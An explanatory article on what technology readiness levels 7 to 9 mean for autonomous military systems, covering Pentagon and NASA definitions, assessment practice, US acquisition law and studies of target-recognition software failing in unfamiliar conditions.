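# Technology readiness levels 7 to 9 for autonomous military systems

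## What technology readiness levels are and how armed forces use them

A technology readiness level (TRL) is a rating, from 1 to 9, of how mature a technology is. At level 1, researchers have observed and reported the basic principles, and at level 9, the finished system has succeeded on missions. Space agencies, armed forces and research funders use the scale as shorthand. An engineer who calls a sensor "TRL 4", for example, means that it has worked on a laboratory bench but not much beyond that. Defence officials use the number to help decide whether to start full development of a weapon and whether to begin producing it. Levels 7 to 9 matter most when an armed force is considering fielding a machine that makes its own decisions, because at these levels the technology leaves the laboratory and the simulator.

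NASA created the scale in the 1970s and formalised it in 1989, according to the Department of Defense's *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (2025). The 1989 version had seven levels, the last of which required validation in space. NASA extended the scale to nine levels in the 1990s so that the top levels could cover finished systems. The scale still reflects its origins in spaceflight, as NASA's table in the National Academies' *Definitions for Technology Readiness Levels* requires a level 9 system to be "flight proven".

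The scale reached weapons buying through an audit. In the late 1990s, the US Congress's audit office, now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), compared how the US Department of Defense (also styled the Department of War since September 2025) and leading commercial firms developed products. GAO's *Best Practices* (1999) concluded that the firms owed much of their success to maturing new technology before they put it into a product. The department endorsed the scale in 2001 and issued its first assessment manual in 2003.

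The European Space Agency adopted the scale in the mid-2000s, the International Organization for Standardization published a version for space systems, ISO 16290, in 2013, and the European Commission began using the levels in its research funding in 2014. The British, Canadian and Australian defence ministries also rate technology on nine-level scales with much the same wording. A given level therefore means much the same thing in these countries, but each country sets its own rules for using the levels. The American rules are public in unusual detail.

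### The nine levels

The Department of Defense fits all nine definitions on a single page. In plain words they come to this:

| Level | What has happened |
|---|---|
| 1 | Researchers have observed and reported the basic principles. |
| 2 | Someone has formulated a practical use, which is still speculative. |
| 3 | Analysis and laboratory studies support the critical functions, one element at a time. |
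| 4 | The basic components work together in a rough laboratory rig (a "breadboard"). |
| 5 | A more faithful rig works in a simulated environment. |
| 6 | A representative model or prototype works in a "relevant environment", such as a high-fidelity laboratory or a simulated operation. |
| 7 | A prototype of the system works in an operational environment. |
| 8 | The finished system passes its qualifying tests. |
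| 9 | The finished system succeeds on missions. |

Much of the difference between levels 6 and 7 in the table is the move from a relevant environment to the operational environment. A relevant environment reproduces the most important and most demanding aspects of real use. The operational environment is the real conditions of use, including terrain, weather, other people and vehicles, and the enemy.

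The levels only rank maturity, so a technology at level 8 is not twice as mature as one at level 4. The steps also differ in length. Going from level 3 to level 4 may take a few months of bench work, while going from 6 to 7 takes years. The Pentagon also keeps a parallel set of definitions for software, which matters for autonomous systems because software makes most of their decisions.

### How an assessment produces the number

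Experts assign a TRL after examining the evidence in a review called a technology readiness assessment. Such reviews are the main way much of the US government applies the scale, according to GAO's *Technology Readiness Levels*.

Under the Department of Defense's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guidebook* (2023), the programme manager, who is responsible for developing the system, first lists its critical technologies. A technology is critical if the system depends on it to meet operational requirements and if it is also new, used in a new way, or a major technical risk. A diesel engine that has powered army trucks for twenty years would not normally qualify. The department's examples of critical technologies include algorithms that let an unmanned aircraft sense and avoid other traffic, and a neural network that identifies unexploded ordnance.

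A team of outside specialists confirms the manager's list or recommends changes to it. The team typically has three to five members with expertise in the technologies concerned and no stake in the programme. The manager then gives them test data, analytical reports, design documents and material from the contractor. The specialists compare this evidence with the definitions and assign a level to each critical technology. They can ask for more data first. In unusual cases they can decline to assign a level because the tests were inconclusive or the test article was too unlike the real item. Their findings go up through the service's acquisition chain to the Pentagon's research and engineering office, which gives its own view to the official who decides whether the programme may proceed.

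Strictly speaking, a technology readiness level (TRL) applies to a single technology within a system. An aircraft might have a proven airframe, a radar at level 7 and target-recognition software at level 5. A manufacturer or minister who describes a whole drone as "TRL 7" therefore leaves it unclear which part the assessors looked at.

The Pentagon is fairly open about the procedure's weaknesses. The manager whose programme is under review usually assembles the team, briefs it and supplies the documents the team judges. When a technology does not fit the literal definition of any level, the assessors have to decide whether what it has done is equivalent. Contractors competing for an award have a motive to be optimistic about their technology's readiness. Experts whom GAO consulted estimated that a rating stays valid for only one to six months, while a development programme runs for years.

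Two assessments of the same technology can differ, as a recent Army programme shows. Raytheon and Lockheed Martin are contractors for the third version of the Army's mobile short-range air defence system. The programme office made its own assessment and found some critical technologies less mature than the contractors had reported, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026). Officials could not say definitively why, but they suspected that the contractors had interpreted the maturity definitions in their own way. The definitions are short and leave room for honest differences in interpretation.

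### Where the number matters in buying decisions

A major US weapon programme passes through a series of formal decision points, and the TRL matters most at two of them. Milestone B opens engineering and manufacturing development, when the Pentagon commits to a full design and awards the contracts for it. Milestone C opens production, at first in small lots. The Department of Defense guidebook requires level 6 at Milestone B and level 7 at Milestone C. *TMaF Overview* (2025), from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, also sets a threshold of at least level 6 for Milestone B.

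Calling this a "requirement" overstates the legal position. The guidebook's own introduction describes it as not mandatory. The statute behind it specifies no readiness level, though it does contain the phrase "demonstrated in a relevant environment", which is the language of level 6. Congress weakened the force of that phrase in December 2024.

Before the change, the deciding official had to certify that the programme's technology had passed such a demonstration. An official who could not do so needed a waiver on grounds of critical national security, and the programme's budget documents then had to state prominently that it had not met the requirements. Congress removed both the certification requirement and the waiver. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, requires the official to confirm in a written record that they considered fifteen factors, including the demonstration.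 On a plain reading, an official who has considered the demonstration can now approve the programme even if its technology has not passed one.

Under the U.S. Code's *Independent technical risk assessments*, Congress still requires these assessments before Milestone B and again before production. The assessors must identify any critical technology that has not yet succeeded in a relevant environment. The same standard applies at both points, so a technology that has reached level 6 but never worked in an operational environment would not have to be listed, even just before production. The expectation of level 7 at that stage comes from Pentagon guidance.

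GAO has long held that a technology should reach level 7 before full development starts, one level above the Pentagon's threshold. Its reasons are mainly about money and time. If a team discovers a basic flaw after the design is fixed and the contracts are running, the repair costs far more than it would have earlier and delays the rest of the programme. That is a good argument for requiring level 7 at the start of development. But people in debates about fielding sometimes cite GAO's preference as evidence that a level 7 system works often enough to be trusted in combat, which it was never meant to establish.

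All of this applies to the slow route. The Pentagon also has an urgent pathway for needs it wants to meet in under two years, and a "middle tier" for prototypes and production runs that should take no more than five. On both, a programme that relies on proven technology may be able to skip the readiness assessment. The Pentagon still advises reassessing familiar technology that will be used in a new environment, and gives the example of a vehicle developed for the desert that the Army now wants to use in the jungle.

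Fast programmes have often started with immature technologies, despite the assumption that they use proven ones. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that 40 programmes entered the middle tier between 2018 and 2025, 18 of them with immature technologies, and that seven of the eight current programmes examined for maturity still had such technologies. Army Times' *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026) reported that many were below level 6 and some were below level 3, meaning they did not yet have a proof of concept.

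GAO recommended that the Pentagon require mature technologies at the start of such programmes, or develop the immature ones separately, and the Pentagon agreed. Under the Pentagon's Acquisition Transformation Strategy of November 2025, readiness assessments are to inform risk management in every programme, but during rapid prototyping they could cover only integration, meaning whether the parts work together. For now, an autonomous system on a fast pathway could reach a unit without anyone formally assigning it a readiness level.

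### Autonomous systems and the two kinds of testing

An autonomous system is a machine that carries out a delegated task in the physical world without continuous human control, such as a supply truck that finds its own way across open country. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. This definition is close to the one in the Pentagon's policy on such weapons. The supply truck is not an autonomous weapon system because it carries no weapon, and neither is an armed drone if a pilot steers it by video link and fires its missiles.

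Armed forces test autonomous systems, like other equipment, in two main ways. In developmental testing, engineers check whether a system meets its specification. In operational testing, ordinary military users employ it under realistic mission conditions. A robot truck might do well in developmental testing, by stopping within the specified distance of every obstacle on a test track, but badly in operational testing, because the soldiers driving behind it cannot tell when it is about to brake. The Pentagon's definitions give developmental testing as an example of evidence for level 8 and operational testing as an example for level 9.

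### Readiness, autonomy and performance

A system can have a high TRL without being sophisticated or good at its job.

The readiness level records how far a system's demonstrations have progressed. The autonomy level describes how much the system does by itself, from following a remote pilot's every command to choosing its own route and targets. Performance is how well it does those things, including how often it finds the target, breaks down, or attacks something it should not. Reliability, the probability that a system completes a mission without a defined kind of failure, is one part of performance.

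Armies have used pressure-activated anti-tank mines for about a century, so the technology is clearly at level 9. These mines have minimal autonomy. They need no operator once a soldier has armed them, but they only respond to weight, and the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons excludes them. Their performance depends on the task. They are excellent at exploding under a heavy load but poor at destroying tanks while sparing everyone else, because a loaded bus is also heavy enough to set them off.

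An aircraft that searches an area, picks out armoured vehicles with its own cameras and attacks them without human approval would be far more autonomous than the mine. But if its prototype had flown only in simulated operations, it would be at level 6 at best. Even if it told tanks from buses nine times out of ten in those trials, which is well beyond anything the mine can do, its error rate would still be frightening in a town.

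More testing could raise this aircraft's TRL without improving that figure. The Department of Defense guidebook describes TRLs as "not a measure of design validity" and acknowledges that assessments may leave out reliability and system safety. The Pentagon has companion scales for whether a factory can build a technology, whether its parts fit together and, since August 2025, whether it is ready for its users. None of them measures how often a system decides correctly. The aircraft could reach level 9 while misidentifying one vehicle in ten if the Pentagon's requirements allowed that error rate.

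## What levels 7, 8 and 9 require

The definitions of levels 7 to 9 contain no numerical requirements, so an aircraft that misidentifies one vehicle in ten can reach level 9. Each definition is a single line, followed by a short description and a list of evidence for the assessors to examine. The table gives the Department of Defense's definitions and evidence. Its last column gives the exit criteria from NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*, which state what engineers must document to complete each level.

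| Level | Pentagon definition (hardware) | Evidence for hardware | Evidence for software | NASA exit criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | "System prototype demonstration in an operational environment" | Results of testing a prototype in an operational environment | Measurements of critical properties, including cybersecurity, against requirements in an operational environment | Test performance that agrees with analytical predictions |
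| 8 | "Actual system completed and qualified through test and demonstration" | Results of testing the final configuration under the expected range of conditions, and a judgement on whether it will meet its operational requirements | Complete documentation; the two most serious grades of defect "resolved/confirmed", and few of the third grade still open | Test performance that verifies analytical predictions |
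| 9 | "Actual system proven through successful mission operations" | Operational test reports | Records of the production version, and a process for fixing defects that appear in use | Results from mission operations |

The hardware definitions have not changed since at least 2010. MITRE's *An Actionable Framework for Transitioning Technology to the Warfighter* (2026), which a Pentagon office funded, includes the same definitions.

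For hardware at levels 7 and 8, the Pentagon's assessors also ask what problems the tests revealed and what the developers plan to do about them. At level 7 they ask who ran the tests and how the results compared with expectations. These questions don't rule out level 7 for a prototype with known faults, provided the developers have a plan for them.

NASA applies the same exit criteria to hardware and software. At level 7, engineers must predict how the prototype will perform and then show that it performs as predicted. Level 6 has the same requirement, so the two levels differ in what engineers test and where. NASA's descriptions of software are less precise. "Most software bugs" should be removed by level 7, and the software should be "thoroughly debugged" by level 8.

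### What the key words settle

At level 7, the test article must be a prototype at or near the planned system. A bench rig doesn't qualify, but assessors still have to decide how close to the planned system the prototype must be. The Department of Defense defines a prototype as "a physical or virtual model". That definition alone would allow a computer simulation, but the department's description of level 7 calls for an actual prototype in something like an aircraft or a vehicle. NASA's *Technology Assessment/Insertion*, an appendix to the agency's systems engineering handbook, acknowledges that even clear definitions leave "judgment calls" about whether an item is a prototype or closer to a breadboard.

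*Operational environment* is the hardest term to define. The Department of Defense formally defines it as an environment that addresses the user's operational requirements and the final system's specifications, with no mention of weather, civilians or an enemy. Elsewhere in the same guidebook, the department asks for conditions "representative of the full spectrum of employments", which is much more demanding. But developers may test only the important uses and then extend the result to the rest with "accepted analytical techniques". The department gives a test bed or a test range as an example of a suitable setting. For software, it adds heavy system loads, user interaction, realistic communications and networks under cyberattack.

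In its 2025 table of tasks, MITRE has project teams at level 7 define both the operational environment and the performance criteria. The team knows the system best, but it can make level 7 easier to reach by choosing an easy environment.

Assessors can still apply the term strictly. The Department of Defense gives the example of a head-mounted computer display for infantry. Vehicle commanders and helicopter pilots had already tried such displays, and the department rated the technology at level 6. For the display to reach level 7, the military would have to test it in the infantry soldier's own environment, which can include long marches, harsh weather and combat.

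At level 8 the system must work in its final form. Engineers now test the version that users will receive, so they no longer have to infer its performance from tests of a similar system. The department regards this level as the end of true development "in almost all cases". That description suits a gun barrel better than software that its developers will soon revise.

The system must also work under *expected conditions*, so the evidence has to cover the full range of environmental conditions in which it should operate. The programme sets those conditions. If its planners specified heat, cold and dust but overlooked smoke, a system that nobody has tested in smoke can still reach level 8.

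*Qualified* has a fairly exact meaning in spaceflight. Engineers test a dedicated unit under harsher conditions than the mission should produce, sometimes until it breaks, to find out how much margin the design has. According to NASA's *Technology Readiness Assessment Best Practices Guide* (2020), that unit never goes on a mission. ECSS, which writes common standards for European space projects, places these tests at level 7 and reserves level 8 for formal acceptance of the finished system (ECSS, 2017). The Pentagon accepts developmental testing at level 8 and does not mention margin, so a modest specification makes the level easier to reach.

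The Pentagon's rule on software defects is the closest it comes to using a count at these levels, but the rule covers only known defects. A drone may have few known defects only because it was tested in few situations.

The definition of level 9 depends on the words *proven* and *successful*. The Pentagon also uses "proven" at level 8, where the technology "has been proven to work", so the word does not mark a particular standard of evidence. MITRE groups levels 7 to 9 under the label "Proven Reliable" and names operational testing beside it, but gives no failure rate. The label therefore covers a prototype that has just had its first field demonstration.

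What counts as "successful" depends on the system's requirements. In its guide, NASA explicitly requires mission results at level 9 to verify the requirements. The only evidence the Pentagon lists for hardware at level 9 is "OT&E reports", meaning reports from operational test and evaluation. Such a report may well contain a failure rate, which an assessor would see. Someone told only that the system is at level 9 would not learn its failure rate or the rate its requirements allowed.

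### Level 9 does not require combat

The Department of Defense describes level 9 as use under mission conditions "such as those encountered in operational test and evaluation". A jamming device that ordinary soldiers use successfully in a realistic trial can therefore reach level 9 before it is used against an enemy. NASA requires an actual mission, which makes sense because it cannot practice a Mars landing under real conditions beforehand.

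A good argument for the Pentagon's choice is that testers on a range can repeat an engagement, vary the conditions and record every miss. After a real attack, a commander may know only that the drone did not come back. But the "enemy" in a trial consists of colleagues following a plan and safety rules, and they may never try the tactics a real opponent would try first. Level 9 alone does not support a manufacturer's claim that a system is "combat-proven".

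### What is missing

Neither the Pentagon nor NASA includes any of these in its definitions of the three levels:

- A number of trials. One demonstration, ten or a thousand could all satisfy the wording.
- A success rate.
- A confidence level, which is how often a statistical method would give a correct bound if the whole test series were repeated. The Pentagon does ask for data that show "with confidence" that a technology will be effective, but only in the everyday sense of the word.
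- A fixed range of conditions. The "full spectrum" is whatever uses the programme intends.
- A length of service. NASA comes closest, because it wants engineers to finish life tests by level 8 if parts wear out or performance drifts over time. ECSS adds the duration of the mission to the requirements at level 9, and its assessors may consider how long the equipment has been running.

A programme's requirements and test reports may contain all five, but problems arise when officials or manufacturers report the level without those documents.

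### One successful mission

In its 2020 guide, NASA follows one technology, terrain-relative navigation, through all nine levels. It lets a descending spacecraft work out where it is by matching pictures of the ground against images taken from orbit. Engineers began exploring ideas for pinpoint landing on Mars in 1989. By 2015 they had a prototype, which they flew on a crewed helicopter over many kinds of terrain to reach level 6. The same year they fitted it to a small rocket that takes off and lands vertically, and two successful landings brought it to level 7. They finished testing the flight version in 2020, and the technology reached level 9 in 2021, when the Mars 2020 rover used it during its descent.

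One landing was enough for level 9, but a system that failed on half its missions would also pass a one-mission test half the time. NASA had far better grounds for trusting this system, including extensive simulations and the helicopter flights, but all of that evidence came before level 9. The example also shows that even careful engineers interpret the definitions flexibly. NASA defines the operational environment as the place where the final product will operate, in this case Mars, yet it awarded level 7 for two landings on Earth.

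The Pentagon sets no minimum for level 9 either. Its warning that one or a few demonstrations under favourable conditions are not enough is about tests in a relevant environment, at levels 5 and 6. Operational testing normally involves more than one trial, so an assessor could reasonably refuse to award level 9 for a single sortie, though no rule requires them to.

### A new climate

Suppose an army has used a robot supply truck successfully in the desert for a year and now wants to use it in the Arctic. The Pentagon would advise reassessing the truck's technology readiness level, but does not say how far the level should fall.

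Under the handbook appendix, NASA considers proven equipment "no longer at TRL 9" when its surroundings and the system around it have changed. The equipment drops to level 5, at least initially, though further analysis may show that the new use is close enough to the old one for level 6 or 7. NASA's later guide gives the example of a technology that is at level 9 for observing the Earth from low orbit but might be at level 4 for a landing on Venus.

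ECSS makes the drop depend on which conditions have changed. It distinguishes the operational environment from the relevant environment, which includes only the conditions needed to demonstrate the critical functions. Equipment keeps its level if the new conditions are the same or milder. It falls to level 5 or 6 if the operational environment has changed but the relevant environment has not, and to level 4 or lower if both have changed.

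Under these rules, parts of the same truck could have very different levels, because a rating is meaningful only for a particular mission and place. A sealed radio rated for extreme cold might stay at level 9. The software that finds the road would fall to level 4, which covers laboratory testing, however well it had driven in the desert, because it has never dealt with snow and snow directly affects its task.

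### A software update

The Department of Defense expects engineers to keep maintaining software after it reaches level 9 and to fix defects that users discover. Its definitions include no rule for when a change is large enough to undo the rating.

Under ECSS rules, general-purpose software loses its level if engineers modify its source code for a particular project. It then needs a new assessment, which will probably put it at level 4 or 5. This does not apply if they only change the settings. For hardware, a change to the design, materials or supplier also makes the old assessment invalid.

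Extending the source-code rule to every update of a military drone would be impractical, because even a small patch would make the drone lose its level until assessors met again. The rule could also miss a large change. Developers can retrain a neural network, and so alter which vehicles it classifies as tanks, without changing any source code. Read literally, the European wording might allow an assessor to treat retraining as a change of settings.

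Other guidance offers little help. NASA's 2020 guide does not address the maturity of software itself, and MITRE lists a software readiness level for its framework as "Coming Soon!".

### Reaching level 9 through use

If a unit receives drones at level 7, flies thirty missions with them and reports that they worked, a hurried assessor could rate them at level 9, because the Pentagon's example of that level is "using the system under operational mission conditions". A stricter assessor would object that level 9 applies to the final form of a system and these drones are prototypes. The Pentagon also lists operational test reports as the evidence for level 9, and a unit's account of its own missions is not an operational test report.

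The strict reading is more convincing, and NASA appears to follow it. NASA flew a robotic leak detector to the International Space Station as a technology demonstration, and operators later used it to find the likely source of a real ammonia leak. NASA's guide still lists the detector as an example of level 7.

Skipping a level is sometimes acceptable. Most NASA technologies go from level 6 straight to level 8, because a separate demonstration in space is worth the cost only when the risk is high. But at level 8 engineers check the finished product against its specification, and the thirty missions do not replace that check. The missions are also weak evidence of how often the drones fail unless somebody logged the sorties on which a drone turned back, found nothing or attacked the wrong thing.

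Early use by troops is a normal part of development. MITRE has a separate scale for whether soldiers are ready to adopt a technology, and at level 7 on that scale they try it in "limited operational trials". These trials can provide evidence for a higher TRL if someone collects it properly. Otherwise, a system could rise two levels without anyone learning more about how it fails.

### Why the levels cannot be averaged

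A buyer comparing two drones cannot get a meaningful single number for each by averaging the levels of its parts, because the levels are only ranks.

Drone A has an airframe and a radio at level 9 and target-recognition software at level 3. Drone B has an airframe and a radio at level 7 and software at level 6. The average is 7 for A and about 6.7 for B, so A looks more mature.

Suppose a manager replaces each level with the share of development work it represents, say 10% for level 3, 60% for level 6, 80% for level 7 and 100% for level 9. The order of the levels is unchanged, but the average is now 70% for A and about 73% for B, so B comes out ahead. The scale provides no basis for choosing between the two sets of numbers, so a comparison that depends on that choice is useless.

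Using the lowest level avoids this problem. Drone A's weakest part is its software under either set of numbers, and that software is less mature than anything in drone B. NASA uses this rule, so a system is at level 2 if any one of its elements is at level 2. Even the lowest level may overstate the system's maturity. If engineers have never joined the parts together, the whole is at a lower level than any of them, and how much lower depends on how hard the engineers think it will be to join them.

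The weakest-part rule also loses information, since a drone with one immature part gets the same rating as a drone with ten. To address this, NASA separately assesses how difficult it will be to bring each part up to the required level.

Rating a whole system is awkward in practice, as *Evaluation of Technological Readiness in Mixed Maturity Sub-systems* (2024) shows. Ning, Russell and Flawith set out to assess the maturity of large uncrewed submarines without access to the manufacturers' test data, much of which is commercially sensitive. They first looked at vehicles in or near service, such as Anduril's Ghost Shark and Kongsberg's Hugin. They then surveyed 499 published sources, sorted them by subsystem and assigned a level to the technology in each source. When a source didn't state a level, they judged it from the detail it gave.

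The study rated batteries, ordinary electric motors and hull materials at levels 8 to 9, communications software at 2 to 5, and much of the work on control and machine learning at 3 to 4. It put autonomy below level 8 because it found no maritime system with a proven record of making independent decisions in a complex, changing environment. It rated the vehicle as a whole at level 4 at most.

That overall figure seems too low. Level 4 means a rough laboratory rig, yet the study itself describes motors in active use on the Hugin. This is probably because researchers write papers about what does not work yet. Few people publish on ordinary propeller motors, and the survey found more work on autonomy, where problems remain unsolved, than on any other subsystem. A survey of papers will therefore make a vehicle look less mature than it is, at least for the simpler missions it already performs.

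Ning and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They call an exact level "elusive", warn that the number of articles proves nothing by itself and recommend the method only for comparing subsystems. It works reasonably well for that, since the gap between motors and machine learning is too wide to come from chance differences in what gets published. They also suggest that a statistical approach could produce a level for each subsystem, though they did not try one. An average would have the same problem as with the two drones. A median would respect the ranking, but it would still describe the research literature better than it describes the submarine.

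### Three years in service

Some industries do include operating time in their definitions of readiness levels. Malaysia's state oil company, Petronas, uses a scale from 0 to 7. To reach the top level, "Field Proven", equipment must have operated for more than three years with acceptable reliability and shown a low risk of early failures. Equipment with less than three years of operation stays at level 6, and Petronas expects that it may need extra support for the first 12 to 18 months.

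Petronas also tests reliability much earlier. At its level 3, engineers put a prototype through accelerated life tests, which compress years of wear into a shorter period, before connecting it to a larger system. The company gives no figure for "acceptable" reliability, so its top level leaves open some of the same questions as the Pentagon's, but a buyer at least knows that the equipment has lasted three years.

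Operating time is a good measure for a pump or valve that stays in one place and works continuously. Three years is about 26,000 hours of operation under broadly steady conditions. That is long enough for corrosion, wear and bad welds to become apparent, and the fourth year will probably resemble the third.

Military equipment is often used differently from equipment on the seabed. A missile may sit in a crate for three years and then fly for two minutes. A drone may fly every day, but over the same empty training area, and its developers may replace the software several times. It also faces opponents who change their behaviour, which seabed equipment does not. Waiting three years could make a drone obsolete before it qualified, and the Pentagon's urgent pathway aims to deliver equipment in under two years. A comparable criterion for a drone would have to count flights or encounters with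 targets, under stated conditions and with the software held fixed.

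## Why a successful demonstration says less about an autonomous system

The conditions and the software version matter because any claim based on a demonstration is a prediction that the system will work again in the operational environment. For that prediction to be justified, later missions have to resemble the tested ones in whatever affects performance, and small changes in conditions should cause only small changes in behaviour. The fielded system has to be the one that engineers tested, doing the same job. Somebody must also have decided before the demonstration what counts as working.

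Suppose an army tests a new supply truck on ten runs across a training area, with a soldier driving, and none of the runs includes a flooded ford. The army can still send the truck to a rainy country, because a driver who reaches a flooded ford will normally stop and look for another way across. The army knows this from the driver's training, her driving test and a century of experience with drivers. The ten runs only had to show that the truck itself held up.

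If software replaces the driver, the same ten runs have to support a much broader conclusion, one that also covers everything the driver would have noticed and done. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes 13 problems in testing such systems, several of which directly affect whether the runs justify that conclusion.

### What the operator used to do

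The operator of a conventional system watches the conditions and adjusts to them. An autonomous system has to do both itself, so the Department of Defense wants testers to evaluate those abilities as well. The department warns that the usual human "sanity check" on incoming information may be missing. If a faulty satellite signal shows a crewed truck in the middle of a lake, the driver can look out of the window and see that the location is wrong. An uncrewed truck will catch the error only if its developers anticipated something similar and built a check for it, and testers then have to find out whether the check works.

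Software can also be wrong without giving any sign of it. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes an experimental US Air Force program that recognised missiles. It performed well on data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle. When it was given data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, its accuracy fell to about 25%, but it estimated its accuracy at 90%. A human analyst might also have done badly from the new angle, but would probably have noticed that the pictures looked unfamiliar. The test dates from 2021, so the figures are weak evidence about current software. The mismatch between accuracy and confidence still matters, because a system that cannot detect when it is unreliable has no basis for stopping or asking for help.

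The army knows roughly how tired or frightened soldiers make mistakes, and it has built its training and rules around that, but it has no comparable record for new software. Human operators are not necessarily safer than autonomous systems. The department acknowledges that accidents with its systems kill several people every year even with highly trained operators, and an autonomous truck might well crash less often.

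Leaving a person nominally in charge does not always restore the check. The department notes that in missile defence, an operator may have too little time to respond to an incoming weapon, and may simply trust the machine or refuse to trust it.

### Billions of conditions

The Department of Defense estimates that an autonomous system could easily face billions to trillions of combinations of conditions. It lists about 25 factors under weather, terrain and background clutter, including sun angle, surface hardness, wildlife and radio traffic. Teammates and the enemy add more factors. Thirty factors with only two settings each, such as rain or no rain, give about a billion combinations (2³⁰), and forty give about a trillion.

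Testers could in principle estimate an autonomous system's failure rate even if the number of possible combinations of conditions is huge. If they drew test missions at random from the mix of conditions the system will really meet, the share of missions that failed would estimate the failure rate. Pollsters use the same method when they estimate how a hundred million people will vote by asking a random sample of a few thousand.

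Engineers call the mix of conditions a system meets in use its operational profile, and nobody has one for a war that has not started. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) recommends updating the profile after deployment, because the conditions may change. A single autonomous vehicle would take a long time to sample the large range of possible inputs, so the paper proposes pooling observations from the whole fleet. This is useful once a fleet is in service, but it does not help an assessor judge a prototype before then.

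Runs on a test range are a poor substitute for a random sample of the situations a system will face in service, because the terrain is fixed and the project team may choose easy conditions. Even a success rate measured on a representative sample can hide a failure that always occurs in the same conditions. An autonomous truck could succeed on 99% of its runs but drive into every flooded ford, which would make it unusable in a monsoon, when fords often flood.

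Ten successful runs may provide little more evidence of reliability than one. Bearings and brake pads vary and wear, so repeating a run helps show how often they break. Software usually produces the same output when given the same inputs, so a tenth run along the same dry track adds little new evidence about it. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) treats both the software's true reliability and the dependence between runs as uncertain before testing. An assessor who wrongly assumes that the runs are independent will read too much into a string of successes.

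### Failures outside the training data

If engineers know how far a howitzer fires at 0°C and at 30°C, they can calculate roughly how far it will fire at 15°C, because physical laws connect the three cases. A few well-chosen tests therefore cover a wide range of conditions. A learned component is software that gets its behaviour from training examples instead of a programmer's rules. There may be no physical model that predicts its output, so the Department of Defense calls for comprehensive tests of the whole system.

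Machine-learning models are built on the assumption that training and test examples come from the same distribution (Ngu, Taparia and colleagues, 2025, *Multiple Distribution Shift*). Outside that distribution, accuracy may hold up or collapse, and engineers cannot tell which by reading the code. The Pentagon gives the example of a vehicle that has learned to stop for a certain shade of red instead of for stop signs. It would pass every test on a road where the stop signs were the only red objects. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) argues that a model might reach level 7 and still fail on inputs unlike its training data.

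*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) measured a very similar error in software that identifies vehicles in radar images. Shaya trained a neural network on images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in two simple scenes (sandstone and bare soil), then tested it on images from three cluttered scenes (a factory, a town and a wood). Shaya repeated the experiment with the background blanked out, and again with the vehicle blanked out. With 40 types to choose from, random guessing would be right 2.5% of the time.

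| Part of the image available | Accuracy on unused images from the training scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |

The bottom row shows that the network had learned which patches of ground went with which vehicles. With the vehicle removed, it still identified the right type three times in four if the image came from a scene in its training data. In new scenes these associations caused errors, and accuracy rose when Shaya hid the background. But they explain only part of the collapse, because accuracy still fell steeply from training scenes to new ones when the picture showed only the vehicle.

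Networks now score about 99% on MSTAR, the standard public collection of radar images of military vehicles. When Shaya blanked out the centre of each image, including the vehicle, a network still classified 73.3% of the images correctly, against 10% for guessing. Networks also score highly when shown only the vehicle, so the usual 99% cannot show whether a network relies on the vehicle or the rest of the image. Researchers have known about this flaw since 2004.

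Changing the viewing angle also greatly reduced accuracy. Networks trained on images from a single downward angle scored between 83% and 89% at that angle. With the amount of training data fixed, average accuracy was 57% when the test angle was 15° from the nearest training angle, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°.

Adding training images for only some vehicle types can make a network worse at identifying the others. When tested at an angle 45° away from its training images, a network identified 22.4% of vehicles. Shaya then added images from the test angle for all but a few types. Accuracy on those few fell to 9.0%, mainly because the network mistook them for the types with added images. An army that updated its image library for enemy tanks but not for buses could likewise cause its system to misidentify buses more often.

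These tests were deliberately hard. An army would train on more than two scenes, and telling 40 vehicle types apart is harder than telling a tank from a lorry. When training and test images both came from the full mix of scenes, the network scored 90.8%, so more varied data helps. But an army would need images from the next battlefield in advance to use this remedy. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), by the researchers who built the collection, reports finding no good method for dealing with changes of scene and angle. Shaya also tested a model already trained on about 180,000 radar images, and it scored only 16.8% in the new scenes.

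The size of the drop depends heavily on the software. In *SULAND_v2*, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) trained 35 versions of detection software to find two kinds of landmine lying on the surface. They trained the software on images of realistic dummy mines in Italy, then tested it on images from the United States. They scored it by mean average precision, a scale from 0 to 100 on which the score rises when the software finds mines and falls when it raises false alarms.

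All 35 versions did worse on the American images. Five versions of YOLOv8, a popular fast detector, fell from an average of 87.5 to 42.9. The most robust, RF-DETR-Large, fell only from 88.0 to 79.9. The version with the best score in Italy, 90.8, scored 47.0 in the United States, so a buyer who held a competition only in Italy would have picked the wrong detector for use abroad. Speed, which matters on a small drone, might have been another reason to pick it, because it processed about 400 images a second and RF-DETR-Large only 22.

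Some apparent failures come from the test itself. In the original version of this collection, the labels for the two kinds of mine were swapped in the American images. Correcting the labels raised YOLOv8's average score on those images from 10.1 to 35.0 without any change to the software.

There is less public evidence on cameras and military vehicles. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors trained on public civilian images against new footage of people and vehicles, including tanks, in France and Norway. The best detector achieved an average precision of nearly 30%. The researchers, who work at European defence laboratories and companies, did not report how the same detectors performed on familiar images, so the drop in performance, if any, is unknown. Small or partly hidden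 targets are also hard to detect anywhere. The researchers still concluded that training on military images remains crucial.

The Pentagon's Maven targeting software, which is in actual use, identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon figures cited by Air Force Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven identified fewer than 30% correctly. The figures come from a 2024 Bloomberg report, so they may well understate what Maven can do now.

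### Updates and learning in service

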